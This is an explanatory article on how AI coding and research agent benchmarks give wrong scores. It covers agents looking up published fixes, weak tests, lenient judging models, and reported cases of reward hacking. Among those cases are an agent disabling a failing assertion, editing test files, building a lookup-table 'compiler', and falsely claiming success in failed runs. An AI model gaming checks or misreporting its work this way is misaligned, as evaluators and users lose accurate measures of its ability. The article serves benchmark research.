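Cursor competes with Anthropic for customers who program, so it has a commercial reason to show that Opus scores are inflated. It also promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, as an alternative to tests that use public code. However, Cursor's model had the largest SWE-Bench Pro gap in the study, and the company says it does not consider that model's standard score reliable.

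The percentages depend on the setup. Cursor's copies of the containers predate a SWE-bench update that removes later commits, so current containers should offer fewer chances to search the history. Agents also tried to retrieve answers more often when they were instructed to keep working without stopping. Jain does not report how often the auditor was wrong. The strict harness may have lowered some scores by blocking legitimate uses of the web, and it may have missed lookups through the package registries.

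Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often than older ones. The three Opus models in the table fit this pattern, but GPT-5.5 has a slightly smaller gap than GPT-5.4. In a different setup, Dan and colleagues ran the newer Claude Opus 5 with an open network. Of its 642 attempts, 32 contacted a site that hosts code, and 25 of those downloaded the repository the task came from. That is far below the 57% for Opus 4.8, although the different scaffold and prompt may explain part of the drop.

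### How many passes depend on lookup

Cursor's figures suggest that an agent that copies a published fix could often have written one itself. If 87.1% of attempts succeeded and 63% of those used a retrieved fix, Opus 4.8 passed about 55% of all tasks with a retrieved fix. The strict harness lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without the published fix.

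Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. When GitHub was blocked, the model still solved 237 of these tasks and failed the other 114, about a third. All 351 original passes were unearned, so the drop in score undercounts them, and the model may have failed some of the 114 by chance on the second attempt.

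In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, another repair of the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues (2026) blocked the leaks and compared the results. According to a summary by Dan and colleagues, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so the large difference is strong evidence that this model had relied on leaked answers.

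*Claw-SWE-Bench* measured the effect of repository history alone. Eight models each attempted the 300 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks before and after later commits were removed. No model's score rose. Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2, which is only six tasks.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports the same kind of test on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.4 lost 3.3 points, Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.7 and Opus 4.6 lost 6.9, falling from 57.5% to 50.6%. The Opus 4.6 result conflicts with Cursor's. Cursor blocked the web as well, but saw a drop of less than one point. The two teams used different scaffolds, and an agent's instructions affect how often it searches. Chance probably contributed too. Opus 4.6 displayed the commit containing the fix with `git show` on only 4.7% of tasks, too few to explain a 6.9-point drop unless it also found fixes with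 other commands. Evaluators therefore can't simply subtract a correction measured in one setup from a score in another.

### Research agents

Evaluators can't cut off a research agent's web access, because its job is to answer questions by searching and reading pages. Many test questions are online with their answers. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that builds and runs evaluations, found models looking up answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. The models' performance fell when the researchers blocked the site, according to CAISI's *Background*.

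Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, divide such leaks into three levels:

- *Benchmark metadata leakage*: the search results include web addresses connected with the benchmark, such as its page on a data-sharing site. The agent has not opened them yet.
- *Question-context leakage*: the agent retrieves a page with the wording of the question or the passage it came from, but without the answer.
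- *Explicit answer leakage*: the page contains both the question and the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues find the first level by comparing web addresses with a list of patterns, and the second by measuring the longest piece of text shared by the question and the page. A judging model decides whether a page gives the answer. The judge found 83% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms on one benchmark where people checked the results.

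Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments with Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent, on six sets of medical questions. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for about a quarter of the questions in one set, MedMCQA, and for 1% to 8% in the other five. On MedMCQA, its current answer was right 19% of the time just before it found a page with the answer, and 79% of the time afterwards. The 19% figure understates what the agent could have done alone, because they count a step as wrong if the agent has not proposed an answer yet.

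The other two levels are much weaker evidence that a score is inflated. On two of the six benchmarks, the agent did worse on questions when the search results included benchmark addresses than when they didn't. Finding a question's wording without its answer did not consistently help either.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%. This figure comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. It appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on those without any detected leak (20.8%). But the agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three questions, so copied answers can explain at most two of those four points. The rest of the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty between the questions with and without detected leaks. MedMCQA gives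 a better estimate because it has many more leaks. Leaving out its questions with explicit leaks lowers the agent's accuracy from 87% to about 85%.

Frequent leaks may barely change a score when the model already knows the material. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Even without leaks, MedQA would be a poor test of the model's research ability, because the model hardly needs to search.

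Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

### When the agent realises an answer exists

An agent may search for an answer because it has noticed that one must exist. Jain gives an example involving jq, a command-line program for processing data. The task was based on a bug a user reported in 2019. The agent tried to reproduce the bug but could not, because the container had a version of jq released after the fix. It concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began searching for the solution instead of working one out.

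Jain adds that stronger models can sometimes infer that they are being tested (evaluation awareness), especially when the task comes from an old public repository. This can cause run-time contamination even if the model has no memory of the fix, because a model that recognises the kind of test can guess that the answer is online.

Evaluation awareness isn't the only reason agents look up answers, and these studies don't show how common it is. Adams and colleagues published a transcript in which the agent searched the repository's history for changes that "might give us a reference implementation", without mentioning a test. Programmers often look for existing code to follow, so making tasks look more realistic would not stop all lookups.

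Anthropic encountered unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require web browsing. In March 2026 it revised the Claude Opus 4.6 scores in its *System Card* (2026) because an improved detection process had found three more unintended solutions in the best single-agent run. Anthropic marked them as incorrect, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It also referred readers to a separate post about evaluation awareness on the benchmark.

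The same process found 11 cases in a run with several cooperating agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still answered eight of the 11 correctly. The sample is tiny, but the proportion is similar to the one for copied coding solutions.

### When looking something up is legitimate

Programmers often search the web, and an agent that never did so would be less useful. Adams and colleagues call web search a vital ability for agents and raise the concern that an evaluator who blocks it may measure performance that no customer would experience.

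A reasonable rule is to let the agent use whatever would be available to someone doing the real work that the test is meant to represent. A developer who fixes a newly reported bug can read documentation, study similar code and search old discussions, but can't read the fix, because nobody has written it yet. CAISI makes this point about SWE-bench Verified. But if an engineer's company uses an old version of Django, the Django developers may already have fixed the bug in a later version, and finding and adapting that fix is usually better than inventing a new one. An evaluator could fairly test that skill, as long as nobody presents the score as a measure of how well the agent solves new problems.

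*SWE-Journey* contains an example of each. In one case, the agent copied the Ansible module and so bypassed the work that the task required. In another, the agent had to add new controls for the labels on a chart's axes, a requirement that the benchmark's builders had generated. It used existing code from Matplotlib, a plotting library, as a reference.

Some cases are hard to classify. One Terminal-Bench task involves path tracing, which produces realistic images by simulating light. An agent found smallpt, a small path-tracing program, on its author's website and used it as inspiration without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues do not dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill. Whether the agent earned the pass depends on what the task's author wanted to test.

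CAISI also found that agents sometimes used the internet legitimately in its cybersecurity tests. They read documentation and used FactorDB, a database of factored numbers that is useful in cryptography challenges. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the centre therefore decided to allow software installation and a list of approved sites in cybersecurity tests, but to run coding tests entirely offline. The centre also relaxed an overly strict instruction in CVE-Bench, where agents attack software with a known vulnerability. Agents may now download the software's source code, as a human researcher would, but may not look up details of the vulnerability or instructions for exploiting it.

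Strict rules can also penalise honest work. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) blocks web pages during coding tests and acknowledges that agents may lose information, because some issues link to images or discussions. It also forbids `git log` and `git show`. If these commands can't be disabled in a particular agent, the paper counts any successful attempt that used one as a failure. But programmers use the same commands to find out why existing code was written as it was, so this rule can fail an agent that never saw the fix. Removing the later commits from the container blocks that route to the answer and leaves the older history available.

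Evaluators can have good reasons to choose different rules, but readers need to know which rules each one used. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and noticed the difference only when it read their transcripts. The benchmark's documentation did not specify a preferred setting.

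## Graders that accept work that does not solve the task

Copying a published fix produces working code, but graders also accept work that is wrong. Often the check is too weak to detect what is missing, so an honest but incomplete attempt passes. In other cases the agent tries to pass the check without solving the task, for example by disabling a failing check instead of fixing the fault that caused the failure.

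### A wrong patch that passes its tests

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes an attempt by the coding agent CodeStory at another SymPy task. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as it builds them, but users can turn this off with the `evaluate` setting. A user had found that, with simplification off, SymPy failed to create the point (1, 2) and gave the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although 1 and 2 are real numbers.

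Before creating a point, SymPy uses the function `im` to get the imaginary part of each coordinate. For an ordinary number the result should be zero, which Python treats as false, so there is no error. With simplification off, `im` returned an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so SymPy rejected ordinary points too. The project's developers fixed the check so that it rejects a point only if SymPy can determine that an imaginary part is non-zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever simplification is off.

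The developers' patch and CodeStory's patch both stop the crash that the user reported, and both pass the benchmark's tests. But with CodeStory's patch, SymPy also accepts points that really have imaginary coordinates, which the check was meant to prevent. One extra test reveals the mistake. When it turns simplification off and tries to create a point with the coordinates i and 1, only the developers' version raises the error.

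### Tests with gaps

Wang and colleagues examined the work of three agents on SWE-bench Verified to find out how common such patches are. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed in their pull request. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's test files, they found that 7.8% of the accepted patches had broken something elsewhere. Counting these as failures lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

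The researchers then looked for mistakes that a project's own tests would miss. They used their software, PatchDiff, to prompt a language model with the agent's patch and the human fix and have it write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions to exclude tests with random results. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

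A patch can differ and still be correct, so the researchers reviewed 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be right. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issues did not specify what the program should do where the patches differed. Eleven of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else, as CodeStory's did. Six fixed the bug only for some inputs, and two contained plain errors in code that the tests never ran.

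If the 77 patches are typical, about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, and the agents' scores were about six points too high. These estimates count none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong, so they could be too low.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks. When an agent's patch and the human fix gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were inadequate. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, including 26 in Verified. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 accepted patches failed the new tests.

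One of the 36 tasks concerns seaborn, a plotting library. The agent had to make a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values handle missing data. The original test covers only the case where both lists have missing values. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes the missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then have different lengths. The patch passes the test but fails when only one list has a missing value.

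Some wrong verdicts came from the software that reads the test results. SWE-bench's harness finds the name of each test by searching the printed log. In one Django task, a test's entry in the log took up two lines, and the harness recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. More than half of the tasks in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite had errors of this kind in their lists of required tests. Most of these errors did not change the verdict, but after Yu and colleagues corrected them, 79 previously accepted patches in Verified and 64 in Lite failed.

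Together, the new tests and the corrected lists revealed 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted. The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard. Amazon's agent had ranked first with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%, but both fell to 53.6%.

OpenHands originally scored 53.0% on Verified. Its score was 51.8% after the corrections by Yu and colleagues, and 49.2% when Wang and colleagues instead ran the tests that each project already had. In this case, running more of the existing tests exposed more mistakes than having a model write new ones. The figures come from agents of about two years ago, and current models may make different mistakes, but gaps in the tests remain until someone notices and fills them. These gaps are hard to see. Yu and colleagues point out that the 26 inadequate tasks in Verified had passed OpenAI's review by 93 developers.

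### Checks that an idle agent can pass

Checking the database, as in Anthropic's flight-booking example, works well when the task requires a change. But some of the airline tasks in TAU-bench are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed. For these tasks, the grader passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged, including one that does nothing.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that only returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. On tasks where the request should be refused, an agent that crashes at the start gets the same credit as one that reads the ticket rules and refuses. The second agent has earned its pass, so the result does not mean that every agent's score was 38 points too high.

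Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmark builders and used it to assess ten popular benchmarks. Its main criteria are *task validity*, meaning that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the intended capability, and *outcome validity*, meaning that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. The researchers found relative errors of up to 100% in scores. An overestimate of 100% would mean that none of the score was earned, as with the agent that did nothing.

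Zhu and colleagues also found gaps like those in SWE-bench in other kinds of tests. In KernelBench, agents write programs for graphics processors, and the grader compares each program's output with that of a trusted program on random data. The grader changes the numbers but not the data's shape or its arrangement in memory, so it accepts programs that work only for one arrangement. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised the share of programs counted as correct by 31 percentage points.

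One type of attack in CVE-Bench makes a database pause and uses the delay to extract information. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log. The command's presence there proves that the agent sent it, but not that the database ran it. This mistake raised measured success by 32.5 points.

Some graders make similar errors because they accept any reply that contains the correct text. Such a grader would accept "not refundable" when the correct answer is "refundable", and an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. In TAU-bench, an agent that returned the whole database would pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, also ignored irrelevant material in replies, and its judging model accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A". Together these flaws raised WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

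A check on the final state also does not test how the agent reached it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which between 27% and 78% of the runs that TAU-bench had counted as successes breached procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check. These runs are false positives only if the evaluator meant to test whether the agent followed the procedure as well as whether it reached the right result.

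### Judging models and confident wording

When evaluators can't check an agent's success with a test or a database, they often have a second language model judge the transcript or the finished work. This judge usually sees only what the agent wrote and what the tools returned, and can't inspect the environment. The agent can end a failed run with the same assurances as a successful one.

Advani studied this with tau2-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, which has a database check that does not depend on the agent's words. Among 9,876 transcripts from eight models, the check rejected 1,730. In 616 of these, the agent claimed success, for example by telling a customer that it had updated a reservation and processed a refund. Advani calls this *false success*. These claims did not affect the benchmark's scores, but an evaluation that relies on a judging model instead might accept them.

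Advani gave five judging models a sample of these transcripts, mixed with real successes, and measured their AUROC. Here, that is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 with any of the instructions Advani tried, even when given the full task specification. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

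Advani attributes this to judges taking confident wording as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated transcripts that claimed completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than transcripts that admitted failure, regardless of the real outcome. Marking down an admission of failure is reasonable, since an agent that admits failure probably has failed, but it is a mistake to treat a claim of success as equally good evidence.

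The agent's wording can't be the whole explanation. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved only from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's final message, and it scored 0.61 when Advani removed everything the agent had written. It apparently also had trouble telling from the actions alone whether the agent had finished the task. The judges did no better on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, where they saw only a list of the agent's calls to those apps. They seemed to treat a long, complicated list as a sign of success.

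Judges make similar mistakes in other kinds of evaluation. *OSReward* (2026) found that judges of computer-use agents rely far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), judges of code give too much credit for clean structure, sensible names and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs. *OmniStepBench* (2026) identified 143 favourable verdicts that the record did not support. In many of them, the judge mistook plausible reasoning for work the agent had carried out.

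#### A simple classifier

Advani also trained a simple classifier on the tau2-bench transcripts. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and learns which combinations are typical of false success. On tasks outside its training data, it had an AUROC of about 0.83.

Advani reports that reviewing the 10% of transcripts ranked most suspicious finds 72% of the false successes when the classifier ranks them and 13% when the best judge does. This comparison is unfair to the judge. Based on the published figures, about 7% of the transcripts in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with almost half in the judge's. When half the transcripts are false successes, reviewing a tenth of the set can find only about a fifth of them, even with a perfect judge. AUROC does not depend on this proportion, so the better comparison is the classifier's 0.83 against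 the judge's 0.64.

The classifier had also been trained on labelled examples, which the judges did not receive. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its average AUROC fell to 0.67. An evaluator would therefore need labelled transcripts from the benchmark in question. Even then, half of the transcripts it flagged at the 10% level were real successes. The classifier is therefore useful for choosing which transcripts to review, but not for changing scores automatically.

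#### Judging without a reference answer

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the idea that a judge without the correct answer must in effect solve the task itself. If the judge cannot solve the task, it has little basis for its verdict except how the work looks.

On software tasks, such judges are often too generous. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had models judge SWE-bench patches that had failed the tests. GPT-6 Sol accepted 37% of them, a Gemini model 59% and GPT-5 mini 61%. All three accepted failed patches from stronger agents more often. Some of the patches might have been correct work that the tests wrongly rejected, so another model reviewed a sample alongside the human solution. Allowing for the cases where it disagreed with the tests lowered the three rates by only two to four percentage points.

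*OSReward* found the same tendency in judges of computer-use agents, which accepted failures three times as often as they rejected successes. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes typical mistakes, including accepting a screen that only resembles the right one, missing an unfinished part of the task, and ignoring a condition such as "cheapest".

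The mobile study also tested whether judges favour agents built on related models. GPT-5-mini accepted 23.3% of failed runs by agents built on its own model family and 8.7% of those by other agents. But other judges also accepted the first group more often, so those runs were probably more convincing. When the study adjusted for this, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

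However, a judging model's leniency can depend on the information and instructions it is given. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had Claude Opus mark 4,530 answers to questions about solar-cell data. Its verdict was right for 99.4% of them when it had the answer key, but without the key it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it could not verify the statistics. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) changed one word in the instructions for judging a fixed set of programs, and judges from the Llama and Mistral families went from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many. Evaluators therefore have to test a judge on cases with known outcomes to measure which way it errs.

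A reference answer helps most judges, but not all. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had judges assess agents' tool calls with and without the correct sequence of calls. As the tasks became harder, accuracy fell about 1.5 times faster without the correct sequence. But two strong judges did slightly worse with it, GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. *AgentJudgeBench* suggests that they followed the reference too closely.

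### Agents that aim at the check

CAISI found clear cases of reward hacking, which it calls *grader gaming*, in its private version of CVE-Bench. In that benchmark, the agent has to use a known vulnerability to cause a certain effect on a server, such as making it stop responding, and the grader checks for that effect. In one attempt, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with a flood of data. The server stopped responding, so GPT-4o passed without showing that it could exploit the vulnerability.

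Four other models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, also passed CVE-Bench tasks without using the intended vulnerability. Several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks. Like the grader for TAU-bench's airline tasks, the CVE-Bench grader checks for a result that an agent can reach in more than one way.

CAISI looked for SWE-bench Verified patches that pass the tests but would clearly not work as a fix in the real project. It found five among o4-mini's attempts at 498 tasks, and none from the other four models. In one task, an assertion (a line that stops the program if a condition does not hold) failed when certain lists overlapped. The issue suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the assertion instead.

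Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All five models edited test files on at least one SWE-bench task, but this had no effect because the harness restores the files before grading. On Cybench, all 14 models that CAISI examined tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the challenge, and none succeeded. The low number of successful exploits is therefore partly due to the graders' defences, and an agent that makes the same attempts could score much higher on a benchmark without them. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming tasks, lacked such defences, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite its test files and score 100% without solving any of the tasks.

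The rate of reward hacking can vary greatly between sets of tasks. In June 2025, METR reported that o3, a model since replaced by newer ones, used reward hacking in 30.4% of its attempts at RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and in 0.7% of its attempts at HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. RE-Bench gives agents a numerical score to improve and usually lets them measure it as they work, which probably makes flaws in the scoring easier to find.

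#### Visible and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured what happens when agents can see some of the tests. Each of the 30 tasks asks for a complete program, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Held-out tests then check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. If s_visible and s_held-out are the shares of tests passed, the gap is

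Δ = s_visible − s_held-out.

Almost every agent did well on the visible tests, but the held-out results varied greatly. The table shows three of the programs that Zhao and colleagues examined.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Earlier, genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
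| SQL database with separately built features | 100% | 35% | 65 |

A compiler translates source code into a program the computer can run. For the first entry in the table, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a lookup table of 2,900 lines. Its own "compiler" recognises each test program and returns the stored result, so it can't compile anything else. The agent had already submitted a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, but the software that managed the run kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

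In the SQL database, the agent wrote separate code for each type of query. Each piece works alone, but the pieces do not share the information required when one query combines several features. Zhao and colleagues found that unintended failures like this were much more common than deliberate exploits.

The name "reward hacking gap" for Δ is misleading because the gap includes honest failures on tests made harder by combining features. The gap also tends to grow with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it was about 27 points larger for every tenfold increase in code, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which suggests that much of the gap comes from a lack of skill.

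Letting the agent see tests that combine features did not reliably help. It reduced the gap on the SQL task from 35 points to 9, but increased the gap on the C compiler task by 25.

### Intent and the score

It is often impossible to tell whether an agent meant to exploit a test. o4-mini disabled a failing assertion, and CodeStory's patch disabled a check that was raising a false alarm. CAISI classifies the first as gaming, while Wang and colleagues treat the second as an ordinary bug, but the edits are so similar that the code alone could hardly justify the distinction. The lookup-table compiler is a much clearer case, because stored answers to the visible tests have no use except to pass them.

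A transcript can help if the agent states its plan. If it writes that it will change a test because it can't fix the bug, there is little doubt about its intent. But written reasoning can also mislead. Of the eight models Advani tested, Qwen3-Max-Thinking claimed success in the largest share of its failed runs, 79%. In its reasoning, the model explained why its actions should have worked but did not check whether they had. The text would look much the same whether the model was mistaken or making excuses.

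By NIST's standard, the agent's intent makes no difference to the score, so CodeStory's patch and the lookup-table compiler both count as unearned passes.

The distinction matters more when someone repairs the benchmark or predicts how a model will behave elsewhere. Additional tests would catch CodeStory's mistake, and probably the same mistake by any other agent. An agent that looks for ways around a check may find another one after the repair, so the evaluator also has to keep the agent from accessing the grader, and can use automated scans to look for remaining loopholes. Such an agent may also look for ways around the tests in a customer's project, where no harness restores the test files afterwards.

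## Tasks that reject correct work or cannot be solved as written

Graders also fail correct work. These false negatives lower scores, but they can lead to false positives too. When a test requires something the instructions never mention, an agent can pass by remembering the official fix or looking it up, but not by working from the instructions alone.

The tests in the pylint task, for example, import a function called `get_annotation` that the task never mentions. The user only wanted the diagram tool to display something like `a : String` for a parameter declared as `a: str = None`, and there are many ways to program this. If the agent's code has no function with that name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, so the agent fails even if its diagrams are correct.

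OpenAI calls tests like this *narrow*, because they insist on one particular way of writing the solution. It calls tests *wide* if they check for behaviour that the task description leaves out. Its example of a wide test concerns SymPy's function `nthroot_mod`, which solves equations of the form

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p).

The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user noticed that it misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, the result of `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17.

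The developers' pull request closed this issue and two others, and according to its release note, the function now supports composite moduli (non-prime values of p). The benchmark's description covers only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. Models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

### How an unfair test rewards exposure

Suppose two models are equally good at programming, but one saw the benchmark in training. Let u be the share of tasks that both could solve but that have an unstated requirement. Let g be the chance that the unexposed model happens to meet the requirement, and k the chance that the exposed model does. If they do equally well on all the other tasks, the exposed model leads by

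u × (k − g).

With u = 15%, g = 10% and k = 50%, the lead is six percentage points, although the models have the same skill.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are worth 6.2 points. That would have been a large lead, since the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. Exposure may not explain all 31 solutions, because a model can sometimes guess what a test requires.

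The problem also gets worse as models improve. Once a model can solve nearly all the fair tasks, it can raise its score mainly by passing unfair ones, and knowing the official fix is one of the few ways to do that.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

For its audit, published in February 2026, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of these tasks independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

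The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Of all 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, 18.8% had tests that were too wide, and 5.1% had other problems. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model, o3, had trouble with them. Unfair tests are one cause of such trouble. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for all 500 would be 16.4%. The true rate could be higher, because the selection would miss an unfair task that o3 passed every time, perhaps because it had memorized the fix. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for SWE-bench Verified.

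A model that failed these 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was less than three points lower, so the benchmark had little room left to measure real progress. The limit isn't exact, since some of the 82 tasks are merely very hard, but a score well above it would be a reason to look for contamination.

Developers who screened the tasks in 2024 missed these flaws. OpenAI later explained in its SWE-Bench Pro audit that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to define what any correct solution must do. They also write issues for colleagues who can ask questions. A reviewer who can see the official fix can easily overlook how much of it an agent would have to guess.

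### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro adds requirements and names to the task descriptions to prevent failures like the one in the pylint task. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this also changes what the benchmark measures. Working from a prepared specification is a different task from interpreting a user's bug report. The benchmark's builders acknowledged that their tests could still reject valid alternatives.

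OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In eight months, the share of the 731 public tasks solved by the best models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

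In the first review, agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them judge whether an unstated requirement was clear from the project's conventions or impossible to infer. After several independent investigations of a task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

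In the second review, five software engineers assessed each task, judging it from the description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI finally estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

The engineers were stricter than the agent-assisted review and more often found several faults in the same task. None of the 286 tasks had "not broken" as its most common label from the engineers, so the 37 tasks they flagged but did not count as broken probably had milder or disputed problems.

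The largest disagreement was about low-coverage tests, which check so little that incomplete work can pass. The engineers most often chose this as the problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (30 tasks) in the agent-assisted review. The difference may arise because the agents studied how models' attempts had failed. An overly strict test produces an error message to investigate, but a weak test produces a pass that looks like any other. The initial filter may have missed weak tests for the same reason, and neither review covered the 445 tasks it did not flag.

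Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other faults mostly lower them, so the faults do not show that models are 30 points better than their SWE-Bench Pro scores. Excluding the 30 low-coverage tasks, the agent-assisted review found 170 tasks that are unfair to the agent. A model that failed all of these and solved every other task would score 76.7%. The same calculation with the engineers' figures gives 75.4%.

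The best reported score, 80.3%, is higher than both limits, so that model must have passed at least 26 tasks that reviewers considered unfair. It may have guessed some of the requirements from the project's conventions, but Cursor's experiment suggests that it may have copied the official fixes, which meet every unstated requirement. When Opus 4.8 could no longer find published fixes, its score fell from above both limits to below them.

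The startup Datacurve drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. In one rejected solution, the agent had written inline some logic that the official fix put in a private helper function, which the tests tried to import.

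Datacurve sampled at random, which is an advantage over OpenAI's selection, but it was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that judging models often accept wrong patches, so the 24% may also be too high.

### Unfair tasks in other benchmarks

False negatives also occur in tests of agents that use websites and desktop programs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five such benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged every attempt, and people reviewed all the disagreements and a sample of the other cases. The benchmarks' graders had wrongly rejected 16 attempts (10.7%), and another seven (4.7%) had failed because the task was broken.

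WebArena failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. A task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, required agents to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Five of 23 WebArena failures were graded wrongly, while Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures in WorkArena, which checks database records. These are shares of failures, so the effect on a score depends on how often agents fail. If an agent fails half its tasks and the graders wrongly reject 10.7% of those attempts, its score is about five points too low.

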